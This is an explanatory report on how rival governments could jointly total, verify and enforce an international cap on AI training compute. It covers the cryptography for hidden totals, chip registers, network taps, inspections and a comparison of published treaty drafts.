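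The result depends heavily on the inputs. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, about a 56% chance of winning is enough to justify defecting. Governments also probably don't consider defeat by a rival as bad as nuclear war, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge could make defection more tempting. The model does give one good reason for frequent reporting. The other blocs can easily notice when one stops decrypting, so it has less time to build a lead before they respond.

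### Learning the answer first

The last holder to contribute has the same advantage as the last computing party to send its sum. In a dispute over the 105 units, even a day's head start could give A time to warn its developer to alter the logs, or C time to prepare a public accusation.

The holders could send their partial results to a neutral institution, which would combine them and publish the answer to everybody at once. But that institution would learn the answer first, and C would have to trust it not to tell A before publishing.

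Another method avoids the intermediary. Each bloc encrypts its contribution with a temporary key and sends it to the other side. The two then take turns revealing their keys one binary digit at a time. If A stops when each side is missing 20 digits, both can find the rest by trying about a million combinations. By stopping early, A can get at most one digit ahead, which halves the number of combinations it has to try.

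This works well only if the two sides have similar computing power. A government with computers a thousand times faster could stop about ten digits sooner and still finish first, and governments with large AI data centers have plenty of computers. Each side would also have to prove in advance that its locked contribution was real. For most agreements, a neutral publisher is probably better, since it needs no key share and can't decrypt anything before the holders agree.

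### Distrust of the other side's hardware

Each holder can keep its key share on a computer of its own design and publish a mathematical proof that its partial result is correct, so A can get the right total without trusting C's machines. But if the members use sealed devices to prevent secret decryption, C has to trust that the device in A won't decrypt C's report.

Aarne and Petrie describe a solution for AI chips that would also work for these devices. Everything would pass through two processors that follow the same specification, one made by each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in A's processor would be useless unless C's had the same one. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they didn't think the blocs were working together.

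Using two processors might, for example, raise the cost of an AI chip's security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. For a few dozen key devices, the extra cost would hardly matter. Reliability would matter more, because a fault in either processor would stop the device. The part that compares the two outputs also needs a casing that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several casings, each from a different bloc.

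Rivals would have to examine these devices unusually closely. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think a joint design, in which every choice needs a stated reason, would make such sabotage much harder. But a device's physical protection is harder to verify than a chip's logic, so the most suspicious states might insist on designing the protection from scratch.

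Random testing can uncover tampering during production. If inspectors took apart one AI chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. There are too few key devices for such sparse sampling, but the members could afford to destroy most of them. A could supply ten devices and let C choose nine to take apart. A single rigged device would then have a one-in-ten chance of escaping inspection, though the inspection would miss any weakness that C's engineers didn't know how to look for.

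### Encrypted reports that someone stores

A quorum doesn't protect against an attacker who can break the encryption itself, because that attacker could calculate the decryption key from public information without any of the seven key shares. The NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

Three days after that warning, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. Both are moving their systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

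The companies named no algorithms, and neither did NIST, the US standards agency, as Soghoian (2026) noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* the day before the joint announcement. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) looked at what the NSA told its users to stop using. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. But Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe any of the listed algorithms as broken.

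If Valsorda is right, joint keys have a serious problem. Turning 40 into 2^40 and multiplying is a simplified form of ElGamal encryption, which programmers often run on these curves. Anyone who had copied the three encrypted subtotals might eventually read all of them. C could switch to a better method for its next report, but that wouldn't protect the copies already made.

The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which should resist future quantum computers. One of these standards, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. Governments could use it to protect messages between their offices, but it doesn't let anyone add up encrypted figures. Many newer systems that do allow addition rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and Anthropic had published separate findings about those on November 30.

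Anthropic's main result on lattice cryptography is a method by which a quantum computer could attack some lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of expert cryptographers, found that the method needs vastly more computation than the best existing attacks on NIST's lattice standards. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of those standards. The group expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten practical systems. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on mainstream lattice systems that use ordinary computers, and other results in the same papers support lattices without the extra structure.

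Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack gains its advantage only when the lattice's degree, one measure of its size, is extremely large. NIST's standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, so Ryan saw no need for their users to do anything yet. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Systems that compute on encrypted data commonly use degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands. That doesn't make the attack practical against them, but the reassurance about NIST's standards doesn't automatically extend to them, so a compute agreement would need its own assessment.

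CIRG recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that a weak method is easy to replace. C could follow this advice by splitting its 30 into two random numbers, such as 420 and 610, which add up to 1,030, or 30 after dropping the thousand. It would encrypt each number with a different method. The members would add up each set separately, then combine the two sums. An attacker would have to break both methods to learn the 30. However, each holder would have to look after two key shares, and the members could be locked out in two ways.

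### Secret sharing without a mathematical assumption

Splitting the decryption key doesn't make the encryption any stronger. A single key share reveals nothing, but the encrypted 30 stays secret only as long as nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind the encryption. If the figure itself is split instead, someone with only two of A's three shares can't recover it, even with a new theorem or a quantum computer.

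The shares are most vulnerable in transit. If A sends its three shares over the internet with ordinary encryption, an adversary can record all three messages, break the encryption years later, and add up the shares. The finished system's secrecy would then depend on the same mathematics as before.

Governments can close this gap with a one-time pad, a list of random numbers that sender and recipient exchange in person. If the next number on A's list is 455, A adds it to its first share, 712, and sends the result modulo 1000, which is 167. Party 1 subtracts 455, also modulo 1000, and gets 712 back. Anyone who intercepts the 167 learns nothing about the share, now or later, as long as both sides use each number only once and then destroy it.

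One-time pads are impractical for most internet traffic because the list of random numbers has to be as long as the messages, but compute reports are tiny. If 1,000 sites each sent a 16-byte share to a computing party every two weeks, they would use about 420 kilobytes of numbers a year, so a diplomat could carry decades' worth on one memory stick. But a stolen copy of the stick would expose every message that used its numbers, and a government could make that copy without leaving any sign.

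The computing parties can also split figures with a quorum, using the same kinds of curve as for a key. If each party adds up its points from A, B and C, the sums lie on a new curve that starts at 105, the total. Seven computing parties with a quorum of 5 could therefore calculate the total while giving each bloc a veto, without assuming any limit on what an attacker can compute.

A yes-or-no answer is harder, because comparing a hidden total with the cap involves multiplying hidden numbers. Multiplying two curves produces a more complicated curve, which takes more points to determine. A quorum of 4 requires seven points, one from each of the seven computing parties, but a quorum of 5 requires nine, which is more than they have. In general, without extra help or a mathematical assumption, such comparisons with a quorum of q require at least 2q − 1 parties.

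With seven computing parties, rivals who want a yes-or-no answer that no future computer can undo therefore have to accept a quorum of 4, which lets one bloc and the neutral party open a report together. Rivals who insist on a veto can use encryption for the comparison, but someone may break it later. Alternatively, a neutral institution could give the parties specially prepared random numbers in advance, which would make the comparison possible with a quorum of 5. That institution would never receive a report, but it could help A's bloc work out C's figure by secretly sharing those numbers with the bloc.

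## How international compute-cap proposals would collect and check totals

Before rival governments can share keys or choose computing parties, they need an agreement that sets a limit and assigns the duty to report. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much longer draft that aims to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people at every mental task. Belfield's International AI Agency and Anthony Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* are less complete, but both include a reporting channel. In all four, somebody reads the individual reports, so none depends on a hidden total.

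| | Miotti | Belfield | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on a training run | 10^24 FLOP | No fixed number | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Who reports | States, on their large groups of chips | Companies, on frontier runs and data-center use | Operators, on all computation on their hardware | States, on every run above 10^22 FLOP |
| To whom | International authorities | Their own government and auditors | An agency at home and an international office | An international technical body |
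| Who else sees it | The UN Security Council, if a state suspects a violation | The agency, as far as it needs to check national rules | Nobody named | The United States and China, in full |
| Who decides | The member states, until they create an agency | National regulators | The agency, after talks with its members | The United States and China, by consensus |

### The four reporting lines

Miotti's treaty would have governments declare where they have large concentrations of advanced chips and how many chips are there. In the running example, A, B and C would each declare a building full of chips, but nobody would receive their compute figures of 40, 35 and 30. The members would promise to negotiate the creation of an agency that could verify compliance and adjust the cap. Until then, they would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations.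 Developers now mostly train in shorter formats, so a literal reading would leave out much of their training compute.

Belfield's agency would check that national regulators do their job, without enforcing a single worldwide limit. Companies would notify their own government before a frontier run and might later need its approval. The largest data centers would also send auditors regular, anonymized usage reports. Anonymizing the reports protects customers, but if the report on C's site leaves out the developer's name, nobody can connect its 30 units with the 75 from the other two sites. Labeling the run in all three sites' reports with the same number, one that means nothing to outsiders, would solve this.

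Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, because of the general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. If C were China, it would not report its 30 units to the agency.

The plan in Keep the Future Human comes closest to producing a cross-border total. Companies operating in the United States would register runs above 10^25 FLOP in an American database. The "custodian" of the hardware, normally the operator, would report the computation performed on it to the agency that keeps the database. Under an international agreement, custodians would report to both an agency in their home country and an international office. The office would then have figures from all three operators in the example, but B's agency would have none because a company from A runs the site in B.

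But these reports cover all the computing the hardware did. If the operator in C performed 50 units for all its customers, the office would see only that total and would have to work out that 30 of those units were the developer's.

Aguirre would later have the chips report directly to the office, so that an operator couldn't change the figure. Clusters capable of 10^18 operations a second, about the speed of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Smaller clusters wouldn't need this permission, but a hundred of them just under the threshold, running at full speed, could together reach the cap of 10^27 operations in about four months.

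Scher and colleagues go much further. A government would report each run above 10^22 FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body before the run starts. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site at the data center, would then each have to approve the run in writing.

The technical body would pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. They would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change the cap alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could invite other governments into its discussions and show them sensitive information, but it wouldn't be required to, so B could host a third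 of a run and never learn the total.

The draft is also unclear about who reports a run that crosses borders. Each government must report runs by any "entity within its jurisdiction", which could require reports from all three host states, or only from A, where the developer is based. The agreement would need a counting rule to prevent gaps and duplicates.

### Where a hidden total would help

One unit in the example is 10^24 FLOP, so Miotti and Scher and colleagues set the cap at 1 unit and Aguirre sets it at 1,000. With a cap of 1 unit, nobody has to add anything up, because the smallest site in the example does 30 units by itself.

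A developer could still try to split a much smaller run, such as one that uses 0.4 units in A, 0.35 in B and 0.3 in C, for a total of 1.05. Under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose, it would have to report all three parts, because the reporting threshold is a hundredth of the cap. To avoid reporting at all, it would have to pass the run off as more than 100 separate ones. It couldn't easily hide the run on small clusters either, because any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, and 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the cap.

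The developer could register the three parts honestly as three small runs and combine them later. Adding up the reports would reveal this only if somebody already knew that the parts belonged together. Inspectors who read the code and data at each site would have a better chance of noticing.

Scher and colleagues want those inspectors mainly to check that each training run uses only techniques from an approved list. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year as methods improve, so a run under the cap can still produce a dangerous model if it uses a new method. Developers' techniques can't be determined from a compute total, so even a perfectly accurate total would not satisfy their proposal.

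The cap in Keep the Future Human is a much better fit. If the example is scaled up tenfold, the three sites do 400, 350 and 300 units. None reaches 1,000, but the whole run uses 1,050. The international office could learn this from shares without finding out how much training C hosts. The sum would matter less for a developer with a very large site. Lee estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site could pass even this cap on its own in a little over two months.

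Even a loose cap would probably have to come down over time. If methods keep improving threefold each year, a cap of 1,000 units would need to fall to about 333 after one year and 111 after two to hold models to the same ability. Lowering the cap could reveal a run's approximate total, even if governments receive only a yes or no. If a run was under the old cap of 1,000 but over a new cap of 900, everyone would know its total was between the two. The members could avoid this by applying each new cap only to runs that start after the change.

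Scher and colleagues also describe how governments might build up to the proposed agreement in stages. A hidden total could be useful early on. In the second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the locations and capacities of data centers. They would also notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. Other countries would begin to disclose how many data centers and large models they had.

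If only the two big powers added their figures together, each could subtract its own from the total and learn the other's. A wider group could keep each member's figure private. Ten governments, for example, could publish how many large AI data centers they had between them without any of them giving its own number. The total would add little to what satellite pictures already show, but the governments would get to practice the method on figures less sensitive than a rival's training compute. They would need to report far more often than once a year before using it on a cap.

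### Checking a figure from another country

A needs some reason to believe the figure of 30, whether it reads C's report or receives only a total. A chip register is a good place to start. Scher and colleagues would give each government 120 days to list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available. Governments would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

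Suppose the register shows 20,000 H100-equivalents at the site in C. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they could do about 41 units in 60 days. If the operator's reports for all its customers add up to 31 units, about 10 units of capacity are unaccounted for. The chips may have been idle, or the operator may have left something out. Power records could help show which, because idle chips use much less electricity.

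A register can't reveal chips that C never declared. Scher and colleagues think a data center with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A high cap is much easier to police than a low one. In the example, the developer would have to move 5 units to a secret site to bring the recorded total down from 105 to 100. This would take about two weeks with 10,000 chips, but an intelligence agency would probably find a site that large. With 1,000 chips it would take nearly five months. Under a cap of 1 unit, the same 1,000 chips could break the limit in a month. Easier policing is therefore an advantage of a looser agreement, even if the agreement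 prevents less.

Sales records can also point to hidden chips. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels, and that foreign inspectors could check just a sample of the records. Belfield thinks a basic register of chip sales could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. All six are from the United States or Taiwan, so the register would miss chips that Chinese companies design and make in China.

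People who work at a site may know about machines that aren't listed in any register. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, contracts couldn't stop employees from reporting a violation, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

### Inspections and their limits

A government that still had doubts could ask for a challenge inspection, meaning a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Scher and colleagues would give the host state 24 hours to let the inspectors in. That is long enough to delete logs but not to remove 20,000 chips, especially since officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both the host state and the requesting state would have to approve the team. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

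The Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. They could also ask for lighter checks at facilities they consider sensitive for national security, where foreign inspectors might get less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and their draft forbids governments from interfering with each other's satellites and other means of observation.

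Inspections have been hard to agree on before. According to Belfield, Soviet objections to them delayed arms control during the Cold War, and the first agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that needed no cooperation. The American drug industry later lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency settled on its standard inspection agreement 13 years after it was founded. AI companies have at least as many secrets to protect as drug companies, and their chips go out of date in much less than 13 years.

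Chips that report on themselves would reduce the need for visits, but they aren't ready. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that mechanisms secure enough to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions could be available within months. Scher and colleagues kept the two-to-five-year range more than a year later because they knew of no significant progress. Governments would then need to replace their chips or add the mechanisms to existing ones, which Scher and colleagues think could take another one or two years if the chips are already on a register. Until then, a cap would depend mostly on inspectors, cameras and power meters.

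### Network taps that need no shared processor

Another approach monitors the cables instead of the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered equipment that would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that the chips could be used to answer users' queries but not to train large models. Baker and colleagues (2025) included network taps in their verification methods, and an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues (2025) proposed a "digital perimeter" that records what passes in and out of a cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for this kind of monitoring in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

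The device uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. Suppose A wants to check the site in C:

1. The device sits on every cable between the site and the outside world and hashes everything that passes through.
2. A receives only the hashes, and C's operator keeps the original data.
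3. Later, A picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure verification center.
4. The center reruns the work that the operator declared and checks whether the results agree, without showing the data to A.

The operator can't replace the data afterward, because the new data wouldn't match the hash. It also can't predict which records A will choose. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and A checks *k* of them, its chance of finding at least one false record is

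1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of a site's records are false, 60 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1% are false, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. These numbers don't depend on how much data the site handles, so a huge data center needn't require more checks than a small one.

Both sides also have to trust the device. C needs to know that the device sends A only hashes, so the design includes a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a cable into two identical signals. C can read everything that goes to A but can't change it. A worries that the operator could smuggle out the results of secret work in the labels or timing of ordinary messages, so the device rewrites the labels using random numbers that the two sides generate together and evens out the timing.

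With optical splitters, each country can check the other's equipment with its own, so the two don't need a processor they both trust. This helps because, according to a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, no single method can assure a buyer that a highly capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. Aarne and Petrie proposed a different solution for rival governments, which was to pair a processor from each bloc inside one casing.

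The taps give inspectors evidence for checking an operator's account of what its chips were doing, and therefore its compute figure, although they don't count FLOP. They could be particularly good at exposing a run that crosses borders, because the sites in A, B and C have to keep exchanging model updates, which would pass through the taps. Auditors might then find that three runs with different numbers were really one. However, Cankaya and colleagues designed the device around ordinary customer traffic, so engineers would have to test whether it can handle the updates.

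The design has other limits. It makes the results of secret work hard to send out but doesn't stop the work, so a developer could train a model in secret and keep it in the building. Somebody also has to guard the site against hidden transmitters. Rerunning AI workloads exactly is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time. The taps also provide no information about a data center that C never declared.

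Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but no working device. They estimate that a demonstration version would cost roughly the salaries of a small engineering team for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts. Two governments could afford to try it at one site each, long before they agree on a cap.

### From an alarm to a response

Suppose A, B and C have agreed on a cap of 100 units, and the computing parties announce that the developer's run has exceeded it. No published draft explains how to respond when a hidden total triggers an alarm, but many of the steps can come from the dispute procedure by Scher and colleagues.

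The run should stop before the members recheck the total. Under the draft, a government that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the developer can resume only with the technical body's approval. Because a pause leaves expensive chips idle, the members should recheck the total within a few days. Each authority would confirm the run number, the unit and the period, and show that it hadn't changed its figure since the first calculation. If C had counted 10 units of rented chips twice, the true total would be 95, which is under the limit, and the developer could resume.

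Suppose the recheck confirms the alarm, but the developer's own count is 95. Somebody then has to see the reports behind the total. The holders of the key shares agree to open them, and the only difference is in C, where the operator reported 30 units and the developer 20. The developer explains that the other 10 units were a separate experiment, which doesn't count under the agreement.

C would raise this with A, the company's home country. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, A would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. They took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but halved its ten-day limit because AI develops so quickly. If the answer didn't satisfy C, it could ask for an inspection. The inspectors would look at the job logs and rerun a sample of the work to see whether it had changed the model. If it had, the developer broke the cap;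 otherwise the run was legal at 95 units.

In this case the disputed site is in C, which has strong reasons to let the inspectors in. If the site were in A, and A were the United States or China, A could block the inspection under the consensus rule. The members could take away the accused state's vote, but the United States and China might then refuse to join.

An overrun of 5 units would hardly justify a drastic response. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so the members could order the developer to go back to a copy saved before the 100-unit mark and delete the later ones. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body ask for such copies, which would help it check that the developer had complied. If the developer had deliberately hidden the 10 units, A could also fine it.

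If a state broke the agreement, the Executive Council could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. Governments would normally try trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. A state that left the agreement would still face the threat of Protective Actions. Before leaving, it would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

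One definition in the draft treats any unauthorized development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which makes small violations more dangerous than they need to be. A run 5% over the cap because of a bad estimate would be in the same category as a secret project to overtake everybody else. Any response would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but each state would make that judgment first and the council would review it afterward. An agreement with a looser cap should separate honest errors from concealment, and should allow force, if at all, only for concealment.

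The council also couldn't formally find either founding member, the United States or China, in violation without that member's agreement. In practice, each would have to be deterred by what the other might do alone. Scher and colleagues accept this, arguing that no agreement can stop a state from taking actions it considers necessary for its own security.

The other proposals offer narrower responses. Belfield's main penalty is to withhold new chips, which would hurt C over a few years but wouldn't stop the machines it already has. Under Keep the Future Human, the remote governor could stop the run directly by refusing permission for more computing, once such hardware exists. Miotti would refer suspicions about highly dangerous AI to the Security Council. The later drafts could also use Miotti's practical idea that governments regularly test whether they could halt a run just before or just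 after it crossed the cap. These tests would reveal a missing phone number or legal power before a real alarm.

### The politics of limits in 2026

No international compute cap is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept one. American policy has since moved further from a cap, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown. In June 2026, the State Department listed nearly three dozen countries that had signed a declaration favoring growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on AI supply chains.

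In November, ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of important technologies and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

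The declaration's signatories want to keep technology from leaking to others, not to limit their own use of it. Still, the group includes countries like Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that host data centers for foreign companies. If its members ever wanted an allied compute total, they would already have officials who meet to discuss AI infrastructure. The total would leave out China, and the declaration may have made it harder to bring China in.

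China's Foreign Ministry responded that countries shouldn't divide AI along ideological lines or form closed "small circles". Zhang (张, 2026), in *正听*, a column in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, argued that the declaration turns supply chains into tools of strategic competition. The column also cites an American think tank's finding that many middle-sized countries take part in several rival AI forums and haven't chosen a side. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if the finding is right, some host states could one day report to a body that included both powers.

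Companies have gone further than governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Next Web reported that on the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Enforcing such a limit would not require a compute total, because an evaluator could test the finished model. But the test would come after training, whereas governments can use a running total as a warning while they still have time to stop the training.

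Dean and Larsen's plan for companies to publish how they divide their compute is closer to a compute cap, but it would limit a share of a company's compute instead of a number of FLOP. In their illustration, a company that isn't slowing down uses about two-thirds of its compute to make its models more capable, while one that is slowing down uses 20% for that and about half to serve customers. An outside auditor would check the figures, and each report would describe some randomly chosen projects that the company classified as unrelated to capabilities.

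A company could start reporting without waiting for a treaty, and its report would cover its computers in every country. Dean and Larsen suggest adding the reports to the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later to financial disclosures, where a false figure could have more serious legal consequences. They don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. With extra auditing, they estimate the error could fall to about 6%. That would be small enough to distinguish a company that spends 20% of its compute on capabilities from one that spends 66%, but too large to detect the overrun in the example, which was only 5% over the cap.

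Computing outside the company's own records is one of the loopholes that worry them most. If a partner had rented the chips in C, the developer's disclosure could leave out those 30 units, and the auditor might never see the operator's records that would reveal them.
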